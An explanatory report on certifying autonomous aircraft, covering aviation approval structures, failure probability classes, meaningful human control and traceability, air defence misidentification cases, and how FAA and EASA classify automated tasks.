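# Human Control and Traceability in the Assurance of Autonomous Aircraft

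## What human control and traceability mean in aviation approval

Before an aircraft may carry passengers or fly over people, its maker and operator have to convince a public authority that it is safe enough. For most of aviation's history, they could rely on a pilot in the cockpit, who dealt with whatever the designers had not foreseen and answered for the flight afterwards. In drones, air taxis and some larger aircraft, software now does part of that work, and the remaining person may sit on the ground and watch several aircraft at once. The authority must then also establish that people still control the aircraft well enough and that someone can trace what it did to causes and to the people responsible.

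Aviation bodies differ in how they use the word "autonomous". *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research & Development Priorities* (2025), a white paper from AIAA, the American professional society for aerospace engineers, defines an autonomous system as one that achieves its goals "within delegated and bounded authority" and with little or no direct human intervention. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), prefers to speak of automated tasks. Its *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) says that a label for the whole aircraft does not help anyone write suitable requirements. On either usage, someone has delegated the authority and set its bounds.

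### Approving the machine, the organisation and the person

Civil aviation gives separate approvals to designs, operators and pilots. In *type certification*, the authority checks a design against airworthiness rules and issues a certificate for it. The manufacturer then builds each aircraft to that design. *Operator approval* covers the airline or drone company, including its procedures, training and maintenance. *Pilot licensing* covers the individual, with higher tiers for more complex or paid flying that require more experience and better medical fitness. The operator holds what US law calls operational control, the authority to start, conduct and end a flight. The operator must also work out how a manufacturer's product fits into its own procedures, as Blanks, Cook and colleagues explain in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control in the Age of Increasingly Autonomous Flight*,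 a white paper for the standards body ASTM.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets worldwide standards, has extended this division to aircraft flown from the ground. ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems* describes standards that, since 26 November 2026, have required companies flying such aircraft internationally to hold their own operator certificates. ICAO had already agreed on a structure for remote pilot licences and on airworthiness requirements.

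Aviation approvals account for the environment only by limiting where and when the operator may fly. For an automated function, those limits make up its *operational design domain*, the declared conditions for which its designers built it. A delivery drone's might be daylight, wind below ten metres per second, surveyed routes and a working data link. The term came from automated driving. The closest older concept is the operating envelope in an airliner's flight manual. Manufacturers must show that equipment works within that envelope, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on large aeroplanes. As the FAA acknowledges in its framework, real flights sometimes leave the declared conditions, and the pilot must then manage with whatever capabilities are available. A safety argument that relies on a person relies on them most in those situations.

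### Severity, probability and rigour

Engineers decide how safe a system has to be by considering what would happen if it failed. The FAA circular sorts failures into five classes and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for every class except the mildest. The table also lists the development assurance level, explained below, that usually goes with each class.

| Class | Effect on the aircraft and people | Effect on the flight crew | Probability per flight hour, on the order of | Usual level |
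|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Slightly more work | $10^{-3}$ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Significantly more work | $10^{-5}$ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, serious or fatal injury to a few people | Too overloaded to rely on | $10^{-7}$ or less | B |
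| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Death or incapacitation | $10^{-9}$ or less | A |

The average is $p = N/H$, where $N is the number of times analysts expect the failure to occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, and $H$ is the total hours those aircraft will fly. Suppose a manufacturer sells 1,000 aircraft and each flies 60,000 hours. At $10^{-9}$ per hour, the expected number of occurrences of a particular catastrophic failure is 0.06 over the fleet's life, so it will probably never happen. However, no single failure may be catastrophic, no matter how unlikely it is, and the FAA treats a calculated figure as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough.

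The scale already accounts for people through the crew's workload. A failure is classed as hazardous if it leaves the crew too busy to do their tasks accurately. The scale was written for aircraft with a crew in the cockpit. When nobody is aboard, an assessor has to decide whose workload counts, and how to measure it when the same person is also looking after other aircraft.

Probabilities are suited to describing failures in parts that wear out, but a software mistake is present in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the right conditions occur. Testing cannot find all such mistakes in a complex function, because nobody can test all of its possible states. Manufacturers therefore use *development assurance*, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The *development assurance level* sets how rigorous that work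 must be, based on the worst effect a failure could have. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes the scale, which runs from E up to A, the most demanding.

Machine learning fits neither method well. In 2023, Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted way to calculate failure rates for a learned component and no agreed way to demonstrate its assurance. Two years later, AIAA still listed safety assurance as one of the two most critical gaps in the field.

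### The pilot in command, and what remote supervision does to the role

The US regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, published in the eCFR, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and gives that pilot final authority over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must explain the deviation in writing if the FAA asks. The legal definition of pilot in command, quoted by the pilots' association AOPA, also requires that someone designate the pilot before or during the flight and that the pilot hold the right certificate.

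Airlines divide responsibility somewhat. For scheduled international flights, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) makes the captain responsible for the safety of passengers, crew, cargo and aeroplane, and the company responsible for operational control. Dispatchers on the ground are jointly responsible with the captain, according to a 2026 notice in the Federal Register. Even so, one identifiable person receives the information, has the controls within reach and will answer questions afterwards.

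Rules for simple drone flights are meant to preserve that arrangement at a distance. *AMC1 UAS.OPEN.060(2)(d) Responsibilities of the Remote Pilot*, from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, bans autonomous operations in the low-risk category. It requires the pilot to fly only one aircraft at a time and to be able to take control at any moment, except with free-flight models. A rule from EASA, the European aviation safety agency, for flights within the pilot's sight sets the same one-aircraft limit but lifts the duty of control if the data link is lost. In the United States, most commercial drone pilots, or observers working with them, must keep the aircraft in view unless they have a waiver, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*.

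The FAA's proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, would split the pilot's role between two positions. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* describes an operations supervisor, who would be the "final authority" for all of a company's unmanned aircraft, and flight coordinators, who would have tactical oversight of flights. Neither would need an individual FAA pilot certificate, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*. Coordinators would issue high-level commands through automated systems, and DLA Piper (2025) reports objections from industry that this effectively rules out direct control by a pilot. The person with final authority would often not be the one monitoring the flight, who might have no way to fly the aircraft manually. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline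 for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reports that the final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, four days before its legal deadline.

Some manufacturers want to go further. A task force of the Aerospace Industries Association (AIA) proposes that regulators read the "person" in "pilot in command" as the entire organisation responsible for a flight's safety. It cites an ASTM study in which about 115 of more than 3,000 subparagraphs in the general US flight rules looked like large barriers to autonomous aircraft. The proposal has some logic, since the law already treats a company as a person for many purposes. But if a certificate names only the organisation, somebody still has to show which human within it could have noticed a warning light and acted.

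Blanks and colleagues distinguish three terms that people often confuse. Authority is the power to decide, responsibility is the duty to see a task through, and accountability is the obligation to answer for what happened. They suggest that an operator can delegate authority and responsibility to software and remain accountable for the result, much as an airline does when it sends its engines to an outside repair shop. They leave open whether a pilot exercises command by configuring the software before take-off. Current US rules allow only the pilot in command, not the operator, to break a rule in an emergency.

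### Two assurance variables

An *assurance variable* is a property that assessors estimate from evidence and compare with a required level before they approve a system. The clearest example in use is the probability of a catastrophic failure, which assessors estimate from failure data and analysis and compare with a required level of $10^{-9}$ per hour. A variable does not have to be a probability, and could instead be an ordered set of grades. Two assessors with the same evidence should reach about the same estimate, and it must be possible for an estimate to fail to meet the required level.

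*Adequate human control*, as a candidate for such a variable, means that a named person can notice, understand and change what the aircraft does, in time and with effect, for the tasks that fall to that person. Each part can fail separately. A supervisor may see an alert and misread it, or read it correctly and have no command that helps. (The definition is narrower than *meaningful human control*, a standard from philosophy and arms policy under which a system responds to human reasons and its actions trace to responsible people.)

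*Traceability* is harder to define because engineers, accident investigators and lawyers tend to mean different things by it. For example, a delivery drone might break off its descent over a garden and drop the parcel in the road.

- *Design traceability* consists of documented links from what a system does back to requirements, data, models, tests and design decisions. Here the engineers can point to the requirement to abandon a descent near people, the images that trained the person detector, and the test that covered this manoeuvre.
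- *Operational traceability* is the ability to reconstruct from records what the aircraft and the people did in a flight, and why. The drone's log shows that the detector took a statue for a person at 14:02:07, that an alert reached the supervisor's screen two seconds later, and that the supervisor sent no command.
- *Responsibility tracing* is the link from an action of the system to a person or organisation that had the knowledge and power to answer for it. The company's operations manager had approved drops beside roads, knew the detector's test results and could have forbidden the practice.

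Good logs do not guarantee that responsibility is assigned fairly. If the records had led only to a supervisor who had eleven other drones on the screen and no command to stop the drop, they would have identified someone to blame who could not have prevented it.

A flight can also have either control or traceability entirely without the other, as two more invented examples show. A cargo drone stores every sensor reading and every route its planner considered, but accepts no commands after take-off. When it heads for a firefighting helicopter, its supervisor can only watch, though investigators can later replay the flight to the millisecond. In the second example, an air taxi's supervisor has a good link, a working override and no other aircraft to look after. The taxi turns twice to avoid a crane and lands safely. Its recorder had failed before departure and the ground station kept no copy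 of the commands, so by the next morning nobody can establish whether the supervisor or the software made the second turn.

Treating control and traceability as two variables is useful in practice because a single score for "oversight" would be middling for both flights and hide that they need opposite fixes. Control is most clearly independent of design and operational traceability. It overlaps with responsibility tracing, which looks for a person who had the power to act. In the cargo drone's case, responsibility can be traced only to whoever designed or approved a machine that accepts no commands.

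### What regulators require and what is still a proposal

Regulators already require some human control and some traceability. The drone rules above require pilots to remain able to take control. For traceability, under development assurance, manufacturers identify their requirements, check that these are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The pilot's written report after an emergency is a limited, older form of responsibility tracing. Part 108 would add detailed records of each flight, according to Crowell & Moring.

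Treating human control and traceability as measured variables with required levels is a proposal. No standard or paper published by early December 2026 appears to define the pair that way. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2025), which compares several sectors, addresses a fairly similar subject. The bodies it covers are concerned about transparency, accountability and the right level of human supervision, but they don't provide a scale for any of these.

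One obstacle to assessing human control is that the FAA does not consider it feasible at present to put a number on the chance of crew error. When a manufacturer's safety analysis relies on the crew to deal with a failure, the manufacturer verifies, under the FAA circular, that the system gives the warning, that the crew will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the action in time. Specialists review this, with simulator or flight tests in complex situations. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may then assume that the crew completes the action, without including a probability of error.

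That shortcut is easier to defend for two trained pilots in one cockpit than for a supervisor whose attention depends on what the other aircraft are doing. The FAA framework acknowledges that traditional methods of assessing failures leave out the range of pilot behaviour and performance. The 2024 circular takes one step towards measurement by implementing a law, passed by Congress after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, that calls for manufacturers to clearly document certain failure modes and pilots' response times to them. Assessors can measure response times in a simulator, which makes them a more promising starting point than the probability of human error.

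## Setting the test for adequate human control

A supervisor who answers an alert within three seconds is not necessarily in control, because response time is only one of several conditions for control. Before finding that a human is in control, an assessor needs a complete list of those conditions, and it must be possible for an applicant to fail each one.

Discussions of human control often start with the idea of a loop. In *The End of the Loop*, an article on US defence policy, DiNapoli (2026) summarises the usual terms. A human "in the loop" takes a direct part in a process, a human "on the loop" oversees a process that otherwise runs by itself, and a human "off the loop" has no part in it. DiNapoli considers the idea helpful for simpler, linear systems.

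Having a person in the loop is weak evidence of human control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that the person may influence only the less important parts of a process. They may also have too little information or too few options, as when the job amounts to pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Even someone with power over the outcome may not know what the machine can and cannot do.

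### Tracking and tracing

The campaign organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, during the debate on autonomous weapons. The principle was that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force, and so stay morally responsible for them. Many governments agreed, but policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to supply one.

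John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone under a powerful drug fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven started from this theory and treated the machine as part of the process through which people act, which gave them two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

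The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They spell out the factual half with two conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let $P$ stand for "there is a person on the landing pad":

- If $P$ were true, the system would register $P$.
- If $P$ were false, the system would not register $P$.

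A system can give correct answers for the wrong reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow in the background. Similarly, a landing-site detector could learn to look for high-visibility vests if everyone in its training images wore one. It would do well on similar test images but miss a child in a grey coat. An assessor can check for this fault by changing only the relevant fact and seeing whether the aircraft behaves differently. No real detector passes every time, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that practitioners may have to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

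The *tracing* condition requires at least one human involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. This person need not be the one present at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

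A single person must meet both parts of the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. No one satisfies the condition, even though no one intends misuse. The same could easily happen between a drone's manufacturer and the delivery company that buys it.

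Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is still under meaningful human control, and the commander is culpable. An operator who deliberately sends drones below the minimum height still controls them. An approval therefore has to establish separately that the flight is safe and lawful.

### From conditions to properties

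Engineers cannot test for "relevant moral reasons" directly. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that designers could work towards.

1. The system has an explicit *moral operational design domain*, and stays within it. This extends the ordinary operational design domain from where the system can work to where it ought to. A drone might be technically able to fly over a funeral, for instance, and still have no business there.
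2. The humans and the software have compatible pictures of the task, of the surroundings and of each other's limits. In one dangerous mismatch, a driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control.
3. The relevant humans have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
4. Explicit links connect the system's actions to human decisions. The *forward link* means that people know they are responsible when they make a decision with moral implications. The *backward link* means that others can readily identify the decisions that led to an outcome.

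For the third property they adopt a rule from Flemisch, an engineer who studies cooperation between people and machines:

$$\text{ability} \ge \text{authority} \ge \text{responsibility}$$

Ability, authority and responsibility have no common unit, so the rule can only rank them, but it still rules out some designs. If a supervisor is allowed to land any of twelve aircraft but can follow only two at once, authority exceeds ability. If the supervisor must also answer for what all twelve do, responsibility exceeds ability as well, and giving the supervisor more formal powers would not help.

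Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider each property necessary, though systems can have it to different degrees, and they accept that all four together may not be enough. They developed the list through structured brainstorming with people from several disciplines, then illustrated it with an automated car and a hiring tool. The list is a reasoned proposal, and they did not test whether systems with more of these properties have fewer accidents or clearer lines of responsibility.

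*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) covers more of the people around the machine. Calvert reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, consulted six experts about related concepts, and derived nine principles. The framework arranges people and organisations by their distance from the technology. For an air taxi, the aircraft, its user and any remote supervisor would be at the centre. The manufacturer, the training provider and the physical surroundings would come next, followed by regulators and society. Calvert calls control near the centre *proximal* and control further out *distal*.

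The map helps identify people missing from a safety argument. It also draws attention to changes after approval, because software updates, retraining and job experience all alter how much control people have. To adapt the framework to a new field, Calvert suggests mapping the field's legal and safety constraints, specifying the points at which a human must be able to intervene, and checking the result with regulators and practitioners. The framework does not set required levels of control, and Calvert presents it as guidance that users should not follow blindly.

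Military researchers have come closer to conditions that an assessor could observe. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, trace a line of work that began with Boardman and Butcher, who described human control as the ability to make "timely, informed choices" that lead to the best possible operational outcomes. A NATO exploratory team then listed six dimensions:

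- freedom to choose among the possible courses of action
- the ability to affect the system's behaviour
- time to decide and act
- understanding of the situation
- understanding of the system
- the ability to predict what the system will do.

Its successor, a research group called HFM-330, dropped the phrase about the best possible outcomes. In the group's working description, people must be able to make informed choices in time to bring about a desired effect or prevent an undesired one, whether immediate or later. This suits an assessor much better, because an assessor can name an undesired effect, such as a collision with a crane, and ask whether the supervisor could have prevented it, whereas nobody can show that an outcome was the best possible.

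HFM-330 described human control but did not set a pass mark for it. Its final report, which NATO released in January 2026, identifies 17 possible methods for keeping control, from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness. According to Nordic Defence Sector's *NATO report on human control in military AI*, the group found no universal solution and warned against treating meaningful human control as a simple attribute. That warning applies to any attempt to make control an assurance variable, though an assessor could still test the parts of control.

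### The US standard of human judgment

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In 2018, US officials told other governments that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that human judgment about when, where and why to use a weapon does not require manual control of it. The department kept the phrase when it revised the directive in January 2023.

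A commander who has studied the weapon, the area and the likely traffic exercises judgment by launching, even if nobody can call the weapon back afterwards. Under the definition of adequate human control used here for aircraft, that commander would have control over the launch but nothing after it. The British position falls somewhere between requiring judgment and requiring this kind of control. Boardman and McNeish quote the Ministry of Defence as opposing systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle".

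The American wording contains no threshold, but under the directive senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. In practice, a level of judgment is therefore appropriate if the reviewers accept it. In July 2026 DiNapoli was still arguing that the department should adopt meaningful human control for its AI. The department can rewrite a directive without new legislation, so anyone relying on this one should check which text applies at the time.

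### Air defence crews with little left to control

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines air defence systems, which are already in use and can find, track and shoot down aircraft and missiles. At least 89 militaries have them. Governments have generally treated these systems as unproblematic because they are supposed to work within strict limits that preserve human control.

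Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems from around the world. They then examined how people and machines interacted in four systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft:

- In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with 290 people aboard.
- In July 2014 a Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine.
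- In January 2020 Iranian air defences shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 soon after it left Tehran.
- American Patriot batteries have shot down friendly military aircraft, including a British Tornado in the 2003 Iraq war.

As machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, in roles that Bode and Watts call "minimal but impossibly complex". Human control became meaningless because the speed of the systems, the complexity of the tasks and the demands on operators left no room to deliberate about a specific target. It also lost meaning gradually, as each new step of automation left operators a little less to decide.

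The gradual loss of human control should worry a civil regulator. Bode and Watts argue that decades of practice created an unspoken norm about how small a human role is acceptable, although no government openly chose it. Drone approvals could shrink the human role in the same way. If a regulator compares each application only with the last, it may find it hard to refuse five aircraft per supervisor once it has accepted four, and then six.

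The study has limits as evidence. Bode and Watts chose incidents that had ended in a shoot-down, so the cases show how control can fail but not how often. Estimating the failure rate would also require cases in which an operator stopped a mistaken engagement, and those are much less well documented. They openly support a new treaty on autonomous weapons and published with the campaign group Drone Wars UK. Air defence crews also face enemies who may be trying to deceive them, while a drone supervisor can often order the aircraft to wait or land. The central mechanism still applies, because in both jobs a person who mostly watches must occasionally make a hard decision using information that the machine has selected.

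Diplomats have started to use the term *nominal human control*. Boardman and McNeish apply it to cases where an organisation includes people mainly to satisfy a policy or absorb blame, and those people have little or no real influence.

### Six conditions that can fail

Bode and Watts name three prerequisites for control at the moment of use. Operators need to understand how the system works, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's decisions instead of over-trusting it. They should also be able to abort. Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), written for weapons law, has five facets, among them awareness, predictability and accountability. These lists overlap a good deal with each other and with NATO's six dimensions. For aircraft, they reduce to six conditions.

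| Condition | What the named person needs | Observable sign of failure | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Permission to change or stop the action | A supervisor must find a manager before diverting an aircraft | Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues |
| Information | An accurate view of the aircraft and its surroundings | The screen shows an old position as if it were current | Boardman and McNeish; Bode and Watts |
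| Understanding | Knowledge of what the system will do and where it is weak | In a simulator, supervisors wrongly predict the next manoeuvre | Bode and Watts; Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
| Time | Enough time to notice, decide and act | The alert comes four seconds before impact and a command takes six to work | Boardman and McNeish |
| Effective means | A command that changes the outcome for the better | The only command is "land now", and the aircraft is above a motorway | Boardman and McNeish |
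| Accountability | Awareness, in advance, of having to answer for the result | The manufacturer and the operator each name the other | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven; Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues |

The sources support the conditions, while the signs of failure are illustrations for aviation. An assessor can check authority and accountability largely from documents and interviews. Checking information, time and effective means requires testing the equipment. Understanding has to be measured in people, which raises separate difficulties.

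An applicant should have to meet every condition for every task. If $m_i(t)$ is the measured level of condition $i$ for task $t$, and $r_i(t)$ is the required level, control is adequate for that task only if

$$m_i(t) \ge r_i(t) \quad \text{for all six conditions.}$$

Some of these levels will be numbers and others will be grades. Averaging them would be misleading, because excellent displays do not make up for a missing command. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues similarly argue that a system that entirely lacks one of their properties is not under meaningful human control. If the supervisor of the delivery drone that dropped its parcel in the road had no command to stop it, the design fails on effective means, however good the alert was.

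The phrase "for every task" also helps with a disagreement about when people must exercise control. Bode and Watts regard interaction at the moment of use as decisive. Boardman and McNeish reply, in effect, that such control is sometimes impossible because the data link may fail, the system may have to react too fast, or there may be more aircraft than anyone can watch. People can then exercise control beforehand by limiting where and when the system operates and by setting the conditions under which it must abort.

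Both can be right about different tasks. Suppose a flight planner sets the no-fly areas and the wind limit for a drone that will be out of contact for ten minutes. The assessor can test the planner against the six conditions, asking for example whether the forecast was available and whether there was time to study it. The planner may well meet them. But the applicant cannot then also claim that the supervisor controls the drone during those ten minutes.

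### Control for safety or for responsibility

People want human control for different reasons. Van Diggelen (2024) lists five purposes from the military debate and separates "safety and precision" from "responsibility and accountability". Boardman and Butcher likewise distinguish *effective* control, which makes a system perform well, from *meaningful* control, which meets ethical and legal duties. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) puts responsibility first and describes meaningful human control as the kind of control that avoids situations in which no moral agent is responsible.

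Most of the time, both purposes favour the same design, since a well-informed supervisor with a working override is good for safety and can fairly answer for the result. They conflict when the supervisor makes things worse. Consider an air taxi that avoids other aircraft automatically, with a supervisor who can cancel the manoeuvre and choose another. Let $e$ be the share of encounters in which the software chooses wrongly, $c$ the share of those errors that the supervisor corrects, and $s$ the share of correct manoeuvres that the supervisor spoils. If all mistakes are equally serious, the override improves safety only when

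$$e\,c > (1-e)\,s.$$

Suppose the software errs once in 1,000 encounters, and the supervisor catches half of the errors but spoils two in every 1,000 correct manoeuvres. Over a million encounters, the supervisor's overrides would prevent 500 bad outcomes and cause 1,998. These figures are invented to illustrate a general problem. As the software improves, there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil, so even a careful supervisor can do more harm than good.

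For safety, the manufacturer should then remove or restrict the override. One objection is that the supervisor would still be answerable for a manoeuvre that nobody on the ground could stop. This objection is sound if the law still treats the supervisor as the final authority, but much weaker if responsibility moves with the control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this, since the human who satisfies their tracing condition can be a designer. They discuss the collision avoidance systems in today's airliners, which pilots defer to by default in a split-second emergency but may override, with policies on when that is warranted. They also hold that pilots should check in advance that the system will let them do their duty, and that designers should make this check possible.

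Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy pilot, takes the safety argument further. Calvert reports that she argued in 2019 that people make mistakes when they work with automation, that machines outperform them at some tasks, and that authorities should certify machines for those tasks. She called this *meaningful human certification* and offered it as an alternative to meaningful human control. Calvert replies that certification is itself a form of distal human control, because a human certifier takes responsibility and the machine still has to serve human purposes.

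Counting certification as human control sets too weak a test for an aviation approval. Every certified aircraft would be under human control by definition, including the cargo drone that accepts no commands, and no applicant could fail. A certifier may well bear responsibility for approving the collision avoidance software. In that case, the applicant should say so openly, name the people who answer for the software's choices, and support its safety with evidence about the software. The applicant should not list the supervisor as a safeguard.

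An assessor can therefore ask what each human task is for. If it is meant to improve safety, the applicant should demonstrate that risk is lower with the person than without. If it is meant to make someone responsible, that person's authority, understanding and acceptance of responsibility matter most, though their effect on the accident rate must still be tolerable. For split-second manoeuvres, the lower-risk design will often be better, provided that a named person accepts responsibility before the first flight. For slower choices, such as whether to launch in marginal weather, the two purposes seldom conflict.

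### Is the concept too vague to certify?

Critics have complained from early on that meaningful human control is a vague term. Boardman and McNeish report that Kwik and several governments see it as a problematic basis for policy or law because it is ambiguous and lacks a unifying theory. Boardman and McNeish also tabulate the rival terms, which negotiators form by combining words such as "sufficient", "appropriate" or "substantive" with "control", "judgment", "supervision" or "involvement". A manufacturer cannot design to such a phrase, and two assessors could both apply it correctly and reach opposite verdicts.

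Defenders reply that the required level of control depends on the context, and that the concept becomes precise once someone sets the level for a given context. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a care robot to respond to signs of distress more reliably than a robot in a shop. Calvert calls the concept's breadth a strength. Amoroso and Tamburrini, whose work on weapons Calvert summarises, propose "if-then" rules, in which the mission, the place and the way a system performs its task determine what kind of human control it needs. An aviation version might let one person supervise several drones over farmland in daylight, but require a person to approve each descent into a crowded street.

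The airworthiness rules for large aeroplanes require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", but engineers had little use for that phrase until regulators attached a number to it. In principle, regulators could define adequate human control the same way, by setting a number for the time a supervisor needs or the share of alerts a supervisor must interpret correctly.

However, thresholds only help once people agree on what they are measuring. The tracking condition depends on whose reasons count and which reasons are relevant, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people who accept the condition can still disagree about whether a system meets it. This is less of a problem in civil aviation than in warfare, because the rules of the air already settle many of these questions. But somebody still has to decide, for example, what a failing drone should protect when it must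 come down either on a busy road or on the roof of a school at night.

The reply is also weak because most of the thresholds do not exist yet. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues leave how much control is enough to a "qualitative and situated analysis" of each case. Calvert and colleagues have proposed a score for how far each person around an automated car can exert meaningful control, but Calvert describes research on measurement as still under way and very specific to each field. The objection is therefore right about the published frameworks, none of which an assessor could apply today without first adding the required levels, but it does not show that nobody could ever certify human control.

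Regulators should set the threshold for adequate human control of each task before they see the applicant's results, and record their reasons. If they wait until a manufacturer has finished its design and simulator trials, the easiest threshold to choose is the one the design already meets. Air defence crews' shrinking role similarly became the accepted standard through use.

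## Deciding which tasks a person controls, and how

Before applicants can set a threshold for each task, they have to list the tasks and identify who or what controls each one. On an airliner in cruise, an autothrottle may hold the speed and another function may manage the fuel, while the pilots talk to air traffic control and decide whether to go around a storm. An assessor who knows only that the aircraft is "highly automated" cannot tell whether the pilots or an automated function would notice that the storm had moved.

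The FAA built its 2025 framework around tasks. A broad task such as navigating the aircraft may need to be split into smaller ones before anyone can write requirements for the software and the pilot. The framework also separates *control automation*, which acts on the flight itself, from *information automation*, which calculates or displays data such as the fuel state. Supervisors on the ground rely on information automation for almost everything they know about their aircraft, so a faulty display can lead them to send a harmful command.

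### The FAA's four categories

The FAA puts each automated task into one of four categories, based on whether the automation can perform the task, whether the pilot must monitor it, and whether the pilot can perform the task instead.

| Category | Automation can perform the task | Pilot must monitor | Pilot can perform the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive | No | Yes | Yes |
| Supervised | Yes | Yes | Yes |
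| Alternative | Yes | No | Yes |
| Autonomous | Yes | No | No |

With assistive automation, the pilot does the task with some help. With supervised automation, the pilot watches for unwanted behaviour and corrects it or takes over, so the designer has to provide the means to do both. Alternative automation lets the pilot attend to other things while it runs, but the pilot does the task in any conditions the automation cannot handle. Nobody can step in during an autonomous task, so the automation must reliably identify and carry out the right behaviour in every possible operating condition.

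The pilot's job can get harder in some ways further down the table. Pilots with alternative automation may perform a task only when conditions are too difficult for the software, and with little recent practice. The FAA notes that proficiency depends on how often a pilot performs a task. Autonomous automation removes the proficiency problem but puts the whole burden on the manufacturer. Even then, the FAA knows of no current method for determining which knowledge and skills pilots no longer need.

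Automated tasks that are acceptable individually can still make an operation unacceptable when combined. The pilot has to understand all the tasks together and predict what the aircraft will do early enough to intervene. The FAA warns that the tasks' combined complexity can become a significant risk.

### EASA's levels

EASA's scheme covers only AI. It comes from a series of concept papers, which prepare the ground for rules but do not bind anyone. Issue 02 of EASA's paper, from March 2024, dealt with machine learning and had three levels. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The new issue also covers symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from an explicit base of knowledge, and gives guidance on advanced automation. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on its opening chapters, describes four levels:

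- **Level 0:** The AI gathers and analyses information in the background. It has no direct contact with a user and no link to a decision.
- **Level 1:** The user makes every decision. At 1A the AI improves what the user perceives, and at 1B it helps the user choose a decision or action.
- **Level 2:** The AI can select and carry out actions, but the user can override it at any moment. At 2A (cooperation) it helps the user reach the user's own goal. At 2B (collaboration) the two work towards a shared goal and share a picture of the situation.
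- **Level 3:** The AI has full authority to make and carry out decisions. At 3A a person safeguards it from a distance and can step in when alerted. At 3B no person is involved.

Under Issue 02, the user remains accountable at Levels 1 and 2, as in current practice. Level 3 would require EASA to reconsider who is accountable. This question was still unsettled in September 2026, when EASA (2026) presented a paper to aviation authorities from Asia and the Pacific. One question the paper suggests for applicants is who remains responsible for a decision or action under advanced automation.

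### Where the two schemes disagree

EASA's levels depend mostly on who has authority over a decision, while the FAA's categories depend mostly on what the pilot must do and can do. The next table applies both sets of definitions to invented functions, on which neither agency has ruled.

| Function | FAA category | EASA level |
|---|---|---|
| A conventional autopilot holds a height while the pilot monitors it | Supervised | None, because it is not AI |
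| Learned software ranks landing sites and the pilot picks one | Assistive | 1B |
| Learned software changes the route while the pilot monitors it and can take over | Supervised | 2A or 2B |
| The same software runs unmonitored, and the pilot can take over when alerted | Alternative | 3A |
| Learned software lands the aircraft while a supervisor monitors it and can abort, but cannot fly | None of the four | 2A or 2B |
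| Learned software lands the aircraft and nobody can intervene | Autonomous | 3B |
| Learned software filters vibration data in the background | Autonomous, if read literally | 0 |

The last function is at the bottom of one scheme and the top of the other. No pilot monitors the filtering or could do it by hand, so it meets the FAA's definition of an autonomous task, though the FAA presumably had in mind tasks that a pilot would otherwise perform.

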